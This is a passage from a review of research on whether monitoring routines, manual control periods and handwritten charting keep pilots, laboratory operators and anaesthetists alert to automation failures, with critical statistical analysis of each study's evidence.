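The correction is strict, so failing it does not show that the other differences were all noise. If the briefing had no effect and the twelve comparisons were independent, four or more would be significant in only about two of every thousand experiments. The true figure is probably higher, because the same people answered every question and the comparisons are therefore not independent. But the briefing group also had the smaller average error on eight of the nine readings in the table. The briefing very likely improved recall, and the evidence is good for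 heading and fuel flow.

The study was too small to reveal much about the other readings. With about 34 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and will often miss a smaller one. On fuel remaining, for example, the briefing group did better by two gallons. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about nine gallons better to about five gallons worse, so the true effect could be useful, harmful or nil.

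The handling of the data adds some doubt. Winter and colleagues removed extreme answers separately for each measure, including two for heading, one for fuel flow, five for engine speed, and eight each for distance and self-rated awareness, but they don't say which group these came from. Removing them would make the briefing look less useful than it was if they came mostly from pilots without the briefing, and more useful if they came mostly from pilots who had it.

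Other answers are missing without explanation. The paper reports no extreme answers for fuel remaining, but the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people compared, show that the comparison covered only 60 of the 69 participants. For volts, the published means, spreads and test result fit a comparison of about 44 people, only 18 of whom had given the briefing. Perhaps many pilots left the question blank because they had no idea. The volts figures would then describe only the pilots who felt able to answer, which is another reason to give them little weight.

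Among pilots without the briefing, the average heading error was 7.25 degrees and the standard deviation was 11.94. Errors cannot be less than zero, so a standard deviation this much larger than the average means that most pilots were close and a few were far off. The briefing seems to have prevented large errors more than it improved answers that were already close. That may be the more useful effect, since an error of two or three degrees in a pilot's memory matters little while the autopilot is holding the course.

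### What the pilots remembered

The questionnaire was partly a test of rehearsal. It asked for heading and fuel flow, which the briefing had named, and pilots who had said their heading aloud up to eight times in 43 minutes could repeat it when asked. The groups were about equal on airspeed and groundspeed, which the briefing had not named. If the briefing had made pilots more watchful in general, one would expect them to do somewhat better on these readings too.

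Rehearsal doesn't explain everything. Pilots who gave the briefing also stated the distance to the next waypoint and the fuel remaining, but they were not reliably better on either. One difference is that heading and fuel flow stay nearly constant in cruise, so a pilot repeats much the same two numbers at every briefing, while the distance and the fuel remaining change each time.

The briefing group's average error for distance was 6.10 miles, and the age of the last reading could account for most of it. A Cessna 172 cruising at 110 knots covers about five and a half nautical miles in three minutes. A pilot who remembered the distance exactly from a briefing three minutes before the freeze would be wrong by that much, unless she allowed for the time since.

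The same explanation does not account for the fuel errors. This aircraft typically burns about nine gallons an hour, or less than half a gallon in three minutes, but the average error was 10 gallons with the briefing and 12 without, each equal to more than an hour of flying. Pilots in both groups had a poor idea of how much fuel they had left, including those who were supposed to have confirmed it a few minutes earlier.

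The wording of the sample briefing may be part of the reason. A pilot who says that the fuel is as planned has no number to remember. But the same sentence in the sample describes fuel flow just as vaguely, and recall of fuel flow did improve. Recall of engine speed showed no clear benefit, although engine speed was also steady and pilots had to verify it as part of checking the engine instruments. Winter and colleagues say that their study cannot explain why recall improved for some readings and not others.

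These pilots recalled the fuel poorly and the heading well, but that doesn't show whether they would have noticed a leak or a wrong heading. Winter and colleagues introduced the briefing to help pilots diagnose an emergency and respond faster when the automation behaves unexpectedly, but nothing failed on the simulated flight. It is also hard to connect memory with detection in recall studies of anaesthetists.

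The comparison group is another weakness. Those pilots flew as they normally would, with no instructions about where to look, while the briefing group had to look at a long list of instruments every five minutes. The study had no third group that looked at the same instruments equally often but in silence, so the difference between the groups could come entirely from looking more often. The paper also does not report how many briefings each pilot completed.

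The higher ratings of awareness are even weaker evidence, because the pilots knew what answer the researchers hoped for. The handout told them that the briefing "is designed to increase your situational awareness", and they rated their awareness after using it for most of an hour. Casner's pilots judged their own awareness badly even without such prompting.

Students in a simulator may also differ from working pilots. Winter and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that commercial crews would need a longer interval. They used five minutes because the session was short. The experiment does not show how much a pilot remembers half an hour after the last reading. However, the tutorial took less than ten minutes, and proper training might produce a larger effect.

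### Questions instead of a briefing

A briefing every five minutes is meant to help pilots whose minds wander, but those pilots may forget to start it. Another person could ask the questions instead. Taylor tried this in a doctoral thesis, *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Reinforced Cue Detection Model* (2019), by having a small group of airline pilots answer questions about their situation during a simulator flight. The questions are meant to draw attention to what the aircraft and its automation are doing, so that the pilot already has this in mind when something fails.

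Taylor surveyed commercial pilots about their attitudes to automation and their problems with it, and used the answers to design the simulated flights. After each flight she asked the pilots open-ended questions and analysed their replies for common themes. They said the questions helped when a system failed unexpectedly. She concluded that questioning pilots in this way can reduce complacency and increase situation awareness, but noted that few pilots had taken part.

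Her simulations come closer to the purpose of monitoring than the students' flight did, because the simulations included unexpected failures. But the conclusion rests on pilots' own accounts. A pilot who has just dealt with a failure may believe that the questions helped, but he can't know how he would have done without them. Comparing how many pilots found the failure, and how quickly, with and without the questions would provide much stronger evidence.

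Questions from somebody else also change the task. The person asking decides when and where the pilot looks. This solves the problem of forgetting, but it leaves the pilot with less to do for himself, and he may learn to wait for the question. In a light aircraft with one pilot, there is also usually nobody else on board to ask the questions.

### A trial with a fault in it

Winter and colleagues called for replications with other kinds of pilots and different intervals. They also suggested adding a problem for pilots to detect during the briefing, such as slowly worsening weather or a failing fuel gauge. A failing gauge would be a particularly good test, because the pilots had confirmed their fuel at each briefing but still could not say how much they had.

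Such a trial would need more people. Suppose that half of pilots would notice the faulty gauge without a briefing and 70% with one. A standard approximation gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold:

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

The 7.84 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance, and the 0.2 is the difference between the two detection rates. Two groups would require about 180 pilots. A third group that looks at the instruments without saying or comparing anything would raise the total to at least 270. The total would probably be much higher, because the difference between looking and briefing is likely to be smaller than that between briefing and doing nothing.

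## Laboratory experiments that hand a task back to the operator

In a laboratory, researchers can plant dozens of faults to test whether people catch them. In the main experiments below, participants sit at a computer and back up an automatic monitor that misses a fault every few minutes, so two dozen people produce hundreds of hits and misses in an hour. The faults are artificial and far too frequent to be realistic, but these experiments measure detection, which the trial of the five-minute briefing did not.

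In the experiments closest to a monitoring routine, the automation hands its task back to the operator for ten minutes and then takes over again. In studies from the 1990s, participants who had done the task manually caught far more of the automation's misses afterwards. Two later attempts to reproduce the effect failed.

### Three tasks on one screen

Much of this research uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation from NASA, which Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). In one window, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre. In another, she keeps two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and occasionally a pump stops working for a minute. A third window shows four gauges for the temperature and pressure of two engines. Their pointers normally fluctuate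 slightly around the middle of the scale, but in a malfunction one pointer fluctuates around a different point.

The participant does the tracking task and manages the fuel by hand, while the automation monitors the gauges. The simulation produces 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. When the automation detects one, it turns on a red light and corrects the fault in four seconds. When it misses one, a green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has to spot the fault from the pointer and press a key. If the participant doesn't respond within ten seconds, the fault disappears and counts as missed.

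A participant who trusts the green light will therefore never find a fault that the automation has missed. To find one, she has to compare the pointer with its expected value, the middle of the scale, while doing two other tasks.

### Automation that is always equally reliable

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. In one, participants did all three tasks over four half-hour sessions. The automation's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

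The 1992 report covers 24 people. At high reliability, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions and left two for the participant. At low reliability, it caught nine and left seven. The groups with constant and variable reliability did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later ten-minute block. After 40 minutes, people with variable automation were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed.

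People with constant automation did much worse, catching about 32% of malfunctions, according to *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from the US Navy programme that helped to fund the work. The same people had caught over 75% when they watched the gauges without automation. Eight experienced pilots showed a smaller drop, from about 70% by hand to about 55% with automation.

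The 1992 report found no significant difference in how carefully people watched between a group whose automation missed seven faults in ten minutes and a group whose automation missed two. But these were subgroups of a 24-person experiment, which could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference, and the experiment in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* did find one.

For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched the automatic monitor off. People who had worked with constant automation now found more of the faults, but still fewer than the others did. One would have expected them to catch up, because they now had to find all 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period without the red light.

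In the other experiment, the participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the faults, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people had missed them because they were busy with other tasks.

The instructions probably contributed to this. The researchers told participants that the automation would watch the gauges and that they should focus on the tracking and the fuel, but participants also had to supervise the automation and catch what it missed. Someone who focused on the tracking and the fuel as told would look at the gauges less, and it seems harsh to call her complacent. But the instructions can't explain why variable automation led to better detection, because both groups received them.

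These results support the simplest argument for a monitoring routine, which is that it makes operators check the automation. But nobody in these experiments followed a routine, and airlines could not adopt the remedy that worked, which was automation whose reliability keeps changing.

### Ten minutes by hand

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tried a more practical remedy on the same simulation. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, the automation stopped monitoring the gauges for ten minutes, and participants had to find every malfunction themselves.

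Everyone in one group took the gauges back from the automation and monitored them manually for a period. In another group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard did so. The control group kept the automation throughout. All the groups detected few of the automation's misses in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more.

Morrison's collection gives detection rates for an experiment of the same design with 18 people who were not pilots. In the two groups that had taken the gauges back, detection averaged about 35% over the first 40 minutes and about 62% afterwards. A paper by Hilburn and colleagues in the same collection compares the groups in the first ten minutes after the automation resumed. People who had worked by hand caught about 60% of the automation's misses, and controls caught roughly 30%. The advantage shrank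 over the following blocks. Pilots who took the gauges back also did better than pilots who did not.

Detection averaged about 35% over the first 40 minutes and 62% over the 40 minutes after people spent ten minutes doing the task by hand. These percentages don't fit the account in the opening paper of the collection, which describes the effect as a reset, with detection returning to its initial level and then declining at about the same rate as before. A reset would have produced the same average in both periods. The ten minutes by hand seem to have done more than undo the decline, perhaps because they also gave people practice at spotting the faults.

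Because the gain fades, the researchers also tried returning the gauges to the operators twice, with twenty minutes of automation in between. Detection stayed above its earlier level, and they concluded that repeated manual periods could sustain the benefit. An operator on that schedule does the automation's job for ten minutes in every thirty and so loses a third of the relief it was meant to provide.

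### Later attempts

In her doctoral dissertation, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) looked for the shortest manual period that would work. She tested 54 students over four 25-minute sessions. Half of them took the gauges back for five minutes at a time, with about twenty minutes of automation in between. They detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they had the gauges, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed.

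*Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) compared the original task battery with a newer version, on old and new types of screen. The study divided 60 participants into five groups, four of which resumed manual control of the gauges halfway through. The return to manual control had no significant effect, but the software version significantly affected monitoring.

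Unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain these failures. Mouloua, the second author of the 1996 paper, supervised Jones's dissertation and co-wrote the 2013 paper.

Failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove that there is none. But an effect that shows up clearly among 18 people must be very large, so 54 or 60 people should have been enough to find it again. Jones's manual periods were half as long, which may explain her result. Otherwise, the real effect is probably smaller than the first experiments suggested, or it depends on unidentified details of the software and the schedule.

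The benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator has twice failed to replicate. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which sets out a computer model of how people monitor, therefore goes too far in describing the benefit as "empirically well understood".

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues studied an earlier step, whether people look at the automated task at all. Their participants worked for 90 minutes on an open-source version of the battery, some with planned periods of manual control. Without manual periods, participants looked at the automated task less and less if the automation worked perfectly, and more and more if it never worked. With manual periods, both trends were much weaker.

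This is the most direct evidence here that taking a task back affects where people look. But the manual periods also weakened a sensible reaction to faulty automation. A fixed schedule seems to make people's attention steadier, which helps most when the operator can't tell how reliable the automation is.

### Doing a task and recording its values

Taking over the gauges from the automation for ten minutes is much more demanding than recording their values. With 16 malfunctions in that time, a participant has to find one about every 37 seconds and press the right key within ten seconds. When she does, the pointer jumps back to the middle, so she knows at once that she was right. Someone who records the gauges every five minutes makes no such decisions and gets no such feedback, and nearly every value she writes down is normal. The student pilots who gave a briefing every five minutes were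 in much the same position, because the autopilot kept flying while they talked. A doctor who sometimes reads scans without AI assistance is doing the task herself, like the participants who take over the gauges.

The difference would be larger if participants had taken over the steering, though. They took back a monitoring task, and "manual control" meant watching four gauges without an automatic detector. So the experiments come closer to testing concentrated watching than hand-flying.

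A check at fixed intervals would be almost useless against the faults in this simulation. Each lasts ten seconds, so a perfect check every five minutes would catch

10 / 300 = 1/30

or about 3% of them. A fuel leak persists until somebody deals with it. A routine could therefore find most leaks and still do nothing for detection in the task battery, and a manual period could improve detection in the battery without helping anybody to notice a leak.

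It's also unclear why the manual period helped in the early experiments. Participants practised spotting faults, learned how often faults occurred, and may have taken the change as a hint that the gauges mattered. The control groups carried on with the automation, so comparing them with the others can't separate these explanations. None of these experiments included a group that read and recorded the gauges during the same ten minutes while the automation stayed on. If such a group had improved as much, that would have suggested that recording the gauges was enough.

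These experiments also do not test whether a written log reveals a slow drift, because participants kept no log of the gauges and each fault lasted only seconds.

### Deciding for oneself

If active work helps people understand a system, people who keep some of the decisions should cope better when the automation fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist. They varied how much control the operator kept and then made the program fail. The amount of situation awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had.

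People with low situation awareness also took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the change from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss of awareness. This supports the idea that people understand and remember information better when they do something with it. The experiment measured recovery from a failure as well as knowledge.

But the active participants were making decisions about navigation. A monitoring routine comes close to that if the pilot works out how much fuel should remain and explains any difference from the actual amount, but not if she only copies numbers.

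Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, cites later work by Kaber and Endsley on a simulated control task. The level of automation had the most influence on how much work people completed, but periods in which the allocation of work changed improved their performance on a second task, which was to monitor something else. An active monitoring routine would need to produce the same kind of improvement.

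### Seeing the automation fail

Another way to make people check automation is to let them see it fail in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with a computer aid that diagnoses faults. People who had experienced failures in training were later less complacent with the aid, which in this research means they checked its diagnoses more thoroughly.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey followed this up with 88 engineering students, who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something went wrong, the aid named a cause, and the student could accept the diagnosis or first check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults without help, and the researchers had warned them always to check the aid's diagnosis.

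For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave five or twenty correct diagnoses, and finally a wrong one. The other students saw no failure until the final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final one | Accepted the wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure | Accepted the wrong diagnosis, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
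| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference between the totals is large, but the statistical evidence for it is not very strong. An exact test, which suits such small counts better than the test in the paper, gives p = 0.049, and one more mistake among the students who had seen a failure would have raised p above 0.05. A longer run of correct advice did not make students more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis.

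On average, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to check correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap was small compared with the difference in mistakes. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at everything they needed to reject it. Four of these five had apparently not taken in what they saw, the same fault that Bainbridge found in routine logs, so a rule that makes people open the right displays would not have helped them.

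These students also had to check and record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds, a side task included only to test whether they remembered to do it. Because everyone had this task, its effect is unknown, but nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis despite it. They didn't have to compare the level with anything, and it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the mistake.

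Experiencing one kind of failure may not protect people against another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards and overlooked fewer faults. But they were no better than the others at checking diagnoses and accepted wrong ones just as readily.

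This may help explain why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. General warnings seem weak, since Reichenbach's students had received one. Experiencing an actual failure works better, at least for a couple of hours and for the same type of failure. Crews who train for fuel leaks in a simulator might therefore become better at suspecting a leak but not at suspecting a wrong waypoint.

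### Who decides when to switch

Recent research deals mostly with adaptive automation, in which tasks move between operator and machine as conditions change. Johnson combined 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and found that adaptive automation had an advantage of about 0.30 standard deviations on safety-related measures (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). With an advantage of that size, the average person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of people without it.

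This is weak evidence for returning a task at set intervals. The safety measures combined detection of critical events, recovery from failures and situation awareness scores. The comparison groups included people working entirely by hand and people using fixed automation, and many of the systems switched when workload rose or performance fell. Only two studies tested whether people could still do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

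Switching too often also hurts performance. In one of the experiments that Hilburn and colleagues described in 1993, the automation took over the tracking for two minutes at a time, and performance fell as the number of switches rose. The drop seemed smaller when participants decided for themselves when to switch, though this finding came from a preliminary analysis.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested the same choice with 24 US Army aviators on a version of the task battery. In some sessions the aviators decided whether the automation should take over a task, and in others it took over automatically. When they decided for themselves, they understood the situation better and trusted the automation more. They also spent less time watching automated tasks. The researchers counted this as an improvement because they considered the extra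 watching excessive, but it might not be excessive in a system that sometimes fails without warning.

A monitoring routine takes that choice away, because the operator has to check even when she feels no need to. The Army experiment suggests that people may dislike having the system impose the change and may understand less when it does, although the experiment tested handing work to the automation, not taking it back. Leaving the decision to the operator also has a drawback, because people who have stopped watching the gauges are unlikely to notice when they should take that task back. Hilburn and colleagues compared manual periods that the system imposed with ones that participants could refuse, and their early results showed no clear advantage for either.

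## Handwritten and automated anaesthetic records

In operating theatres, researchers can compare people who record values with people who only watch them, a comparison the task-battery experiments lacked. While a patient is unconscious, an anaesthetist watches the heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen level on monitors, and traditionally copies the values onto a paper chart about every five minutes. In many hospitals, software now records them directly from the monitors. The anaesthetist has to look after the patient either way, so comparing the two methods should show what effect the writing has.

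Five studies published between 1995 and 2020 compared handwritten and automated records. None found that anaesthetists became significantly less attentive, or remembered significantly less, when they stopped charting by hand. This counts against a large benefit from handwriting, but most of the studies were too small to rule out a moderate one. None tested a routine in which anaesthetists made planned comparisons between readings and expected values.

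### The five-minute chart

Anaesthetists had a monitoring routine of sorts long before Ong and colleagues proposed borrowing one from airlines. J. S. Gravenstein, an anaesthetist, recounts in Eichhorn and Edsall's supplement *Computerization of Anesthesia Information Management* (1991) that Codman and Cushing made the first anaesthetic record around the end of the nineteenth century, to judge afterwards who could give the better anaesthetic. The American Society of Anesthesiologists later recommended recording every five minutes, an interval that Gravenstein traces to clinical habit, not research.

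Filling in a chart covers the first two steps of an active monitoring routine, reading and recording. The comparison is much looser than in a fuel check, because no plan states what the blood pressure should be forty minutes into the operation. The anaesthetist can compare a reading with the patient's normal pressure, with the last few entries, or with what he expects from the surgeon's actions. But he can fill in the whole chart without making any of these comparisons.

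### Noel's warning

T. A. Noel's letter *Computerized anesthesia records may be dangerous* appeared in *Anesthesiology* in 1986. *Automated charting of physiological variables in anesthesia* (Lerou, Dirksen et al., 1988) cites it for two possible disadvantages of automation. Anaesthetists might become less aware of the details of an anaesthetic and how it had developed over time. Automation might also take them out of the control loop of reading a value, adjusting the anaesthetic and reading the value again. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* (Tse, Li et al., 2020) similarly describes Noel as reasoning that people who no longer have to scan the vital signs and write them down may pay less attention to them.

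The journal printed replies that July, including Sarnat's *Do not fear computerized anesthesia records* (1986). In *The automated anesthesia record*, published the same year, Gravenstein argued that anaesthetists are too busy during many phases of an operation to chart anything, so a reliable record requires a machine. Air traffic controllers had a similar dispute over their paper strips.

Noel and Gravenstein could both be right about different parts of an operation. Charting by hand might keep an anaesthetist alert during a quiet hour but be impossible in the ten minutes when the patient is least stable.

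### What reaches the paper

Noel's argument depends on anaesthetists reading the monitor at the times shown on the chart. Lerou and colleagues checked this for 30 patients having eye surgery, over 2,412 minutes of anaesthesia. The anaesthetists kept their usual handwritten chart while a machine kept a second one, which the researchers covered. Both records used values from the same screen, so nearly all the differences between them came from keeping the chart by hand.

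The anaesthetists wrote down blood pressure about ten times an hour, but oxygen saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide and the volume of each breath only 2.7 times an hour, or once every 22 minutes. By the formula for fuel checks, a perfect check every 22 minutes finds a lasting fault after 11 minutes on average. That is far too slow if a breathing tube has come loose, one of the incidents that Lerou and colleagues had in mind. Anaesthetists also look at the monitor without writing anything down, and alarms sound, but the charting itself offers little protection against such a fault.

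The charts were worst in the first 15 minutes, when the anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep and takes over the breathing, and in the last 10. Oxygen saturation was missing for 62% of the first 15 minutes, and exhaled carbon dioxide for 76% of the last 10. Most of the anaesthetists never filled in the gaps from the end of the operation. At the start, they usually did the urgent work first and then filled in the blood pressure and heart rate from memory. Diastolic pressure, the lower of the two blood pressure figures, was wrong by more than 20% for about a quarter of the first 15 minutes. Lerou and colleagues suspected that the anaesthetists remembered the upper figure and added a lower one that seemed to match. These charts were probably better than usual, because the anaesthetists knew about the comparison.

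If an anaesthetist reconstructed a reading 15 minutes later or never wrote it down, charting cannot have drawn his attention to the monitor at the time. Any benefit of charting must therefore come mostly from the quiet middle of the operation, the period for which Lerou and colleagues found handwritten charts acceptably accurate.

Handwritten values also tend to look healthier than the actual readings. Gravenstein describes a study by Cook and coworkers in which the lowest blood pressures on handwritten charts were higher than those the machine recorded, and the highest were lower. *Legal Implications of Automated Records* (Metz, 2001) notes that charting every five minutes lets the anaesthetist choose which value to write down, which matters to a doctor worried about a lawsuit. In these cases the anaesthetist may well have compared the reading with an expected value, but then wrote down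 a value closer to the expected one.

Automated records have faults of their own. Edsall, whose hospital in Massachusetts began computerising its anaesthetic records in 1988, recalls that one brand of oxygen sensor sometimes sent the computer an impossible saturation of 150%, which the computer recorded. Anyone writing that number by hand would probably have questioned it. A less obvious fault is that averaging can understate brief changes. Lerou and colleagues calculated that if the heart rate fell briefly from 103 to 57 beats a minute, a one-minute average could show a fall to only 81, depending on the timing.

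### Tests during real operations

For *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time*, Allard, Dzwonczyk and colleagues (1995) filmed anaesthetists during 66 operations, 37 with a handwritten chart and 29 with an automatic record keeper. In 55 of the operations, a doctor came in unannounced, asked the anaesthetist to turn away from the monitors, and asked for the current values of eight variables. The researchers checked whether each answer was close enough to the true value for clinical purposes. Automatic record keeping made no significant difference to the accuracy of the answers.

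But the machine hardly reduced the work of record keeping. Anaesthetists spent 14.1% of the operation on the record when they wrote it by hand and 12.4% when they used the machine, a saving of about one minute an hour. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from no saving to a little over two minutes an hour. Allard and colleagues thought that the anaesthetists spent the time they saved struggling with a badly designed machine. The study was unlikely to detect any loss of attention caused by giving up record keeping, because the anaesthetists still spent nearly as long on the record.

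Edsall reported that record keeping took only four to five minutes an hour at his own hospital, compared with more than seven for the users of automated systems whom Allard and colleagues filmed. But he was an enthusiast for these systems, and he was writing in a supplement funded by Diatek, which made them.

Loeb (1995), in *Manual record keeping is not necessary for anesthesia vigilance*, studied nine trainee anaesthetists during 36 operations on patients in good or fairly good health. The trainee kept the chart in half of the operations, and an assistant kept it in the other half, which avoided the problem of awkward software. At intervals the monitor displayed a false abnormal value, and Loeb measured whether and how quickly the trainee noticed it. The detection rate and response time did not differ between the two arrangements.

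During the middle stage of shorter operations, trainees responded more slowly than in longer ones, but only when they kept the chart themselves. This may be a chance result, since it appeared in only one stage of some of the operations. If it is real, keeping the chart interfered with their monitoring.

Loeb had earlier tried this kind of test on eight trainees in *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays*. They took 61 seconds on average to notice an abnormal value and missed 16% of the 439 shown, although each stayed on the screen for five minutes. Anybody who read the whole monitor properly every five minutes would have found nearly all of them. In Loeb's *Monitor surveillance and vigilance of anesthesia residents* (1994), trainees usually looked at the monitor several times before they noticed the abnormal value.

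However, the trainees had no medical reason to care about the planted value, a criticism Loeb (1995) acknowledged in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies*. He had ten trainees watch either for the number 10 on a meaningless display or for an absurd blood pressure of 444. Responses to the meaningless number depended on how much the trainee looked at the monitor, while responses to the blood pressure depended on how busy the trainee felt. Loeb concluded that a clinically relevant signal may be the better measure of vigilance. For Noel's warning, a meaningless number still seems a reasonable test of whether people look less often once they stop writing, but it can't show whether they would recognise a slowly falling blood pressure.

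Weinger, Herndon and Gaba, in *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography* (1997), studied trainees during 20 heart bypass operations. They randomly assigned each trainee to an electronic or a handwritten record, with ten operations in each group. An observer noted what the trainee was doing until the patient went onto the heart-lung machine, and a light came on at random moments to test how quickly the trainee responded.

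Response times and workload did not differ significantly between the two groups. But with ten operations in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in response time only if the difference was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. Once the breathing tube was in place, trainees with the electronic record spent more time watching the monitors and talking to the senior doctor, the opposite of what Noel had feared.

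The stage of the operation had a much clearer effect. Trainees took 57 seconds to respond to the light before the breathing tube was in and 31 seconds afterwards. They were also slower while using an ultrasound probe to examine the heart. In 16 of the 20 operations, nobody wrote on a paper chart before the breathing tube was in. The two groups were therefore doing almost the same thing during the period when attention was poorest, and the trial could not have shown that either method was better.

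### Remembering the whole operation

Davis, Green and colleagues (2012), in *Anesthesia recordkeeping*, carried out by far the largest of the five studies. During real operations, they asked 214 nurse anaesthetists to recall ten values. These included the highest and lowest heart rate, systolic blood pressure, breathing pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide so far, the lowest oxygen saturation, and the total fluid. The 106 nurses who used a computerised record and the 108 who kept theirs by hand recalled the values about equally accurately.

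These questions test Noel's warning better than asking for current values would, because he worried that anaesthetists would lose track of how the operation had developed. A nurse who had plotted every blood pressure by hand could be expected to remember the lowest one.

If the 214 nurses were independent, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The briefing experiment with student pilots could reliably detect only a difference nearly twice as large. But the study didn't assign nurses to a recording method. Two hospitals used computers and two used paper, so any difference between the hospitals in patients, monitors or training could have hidden an effect of the method or been mistaken for one. Davis and colleagues checked that the groups had similar demographics, but that doesn't rule out differences in equipment or habits.

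Nurses at the same hospital also tend to resemble each other, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose that 5% of the variation in recall came from differences between hospitals. With about 53 nurses at each hospital, the standard correction divides the sample by

1 + (53 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.6

The 214 nurses would then give about as much information as 59 independent ones. The 5% is an illustration, but with four hospitals, even small differences between them matter a great deal.

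### A simulated amputation

Tse and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 20 anaesthetists at a hospital in Hong Kong. Each took over a simulated patient during a below-knee amputation and looked after him for 45 minutes. Ten used software that recorded the vital signs, and ten charted by hand. After a quiet start, the patient reacted to pain from the tourniquet. The tourniquet was then let down, and he started to bleed.

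The researchers measured vigilance by counting how often the anaesthetist noticed a noise that a nurse made six times with the suction tube. Anaesthetists often take this sound as a sign of bleeding. The researchers also telephoned each anaesthetist during the operation to ask nine questions about the patient's condition, its causes and what would happen next.

| Measure | Automated record | Handwritten record | p |
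|---|---|---|---|
| Suction sounds noticed (mean) | 56.7% | 56.7% | .50 |
| Questions answered correctly (median) | 88.9% | 88.9% | .48 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 (mean) | 34.2 | 46.7 | .02 |
| Share of time spent entering data (mean) | 26.0% | 33.7% | .01 |
| Completeness of the record (median) | 100% | 75% | < .001 |

Identical averages look like strong evidence that the method makes no difference. But individual anaesthetists varied enormously, with standard deviations of 32.6 points in the automated group and 31.6 in the other. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

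√(32.6²/10 + 31.6²/10) = 14.4

For two groups of ten, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.1 standard errors either side of the estimate:

14.4 × 2.1 ≈ 30

The true difference could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 30 points worse with the software to 30 points better. If people who chart by hand notice 57% of the sounds, the lower limit would put detection with the software at about 27%, less than half the rate for handwritten charting. Tse and colleagues concluded that automated records reduce workload "without compromising vigilance", which is more than their data can support. A trial would need about 160 anaesthetists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, by the approximation used earlier for the faulty fuel gauge.

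The result for situation awareness is even weaker, and Tse and colleagues called it inconclusive. They calculated a power of 0.13, so a trial of this size would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one they observed. The questions were also too easy to separate the groups, since half of the anaesthetists in each group got at least eight of the nine right. One question asked what would happen to the patient's haemoglobin without treatment, and the marking scheme accepted either "increase" or "decrease" with a suitable reason.

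The evidence on workload and records is better. The software reduced the workload rating by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 24). The published p value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, but the result is still significant with the usual two-tailed test (p = .03). Every automated record was more complete than every handwritten one. On a 15-item checklist, the lowest automated score was 93% and the highest handwritten score was 87%.

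Anaesthetists who used the software still spent about a quarter of their classified time entering data. Tse and colleagues could not tell whether the anaesthetists used the time they saved to watch the patient.

#### Which method people were used to

Junior anaesthetists at the Hong Kong hospital learn to use the software rather than the paper chart, so the researchers had to teach the handwriting group to use the chart before the trial. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the group's inexperience with it may have raised their workload and made them less vigilant. If charting by hand does help attention, this could have cancelled the benefit and produced the equal scores.

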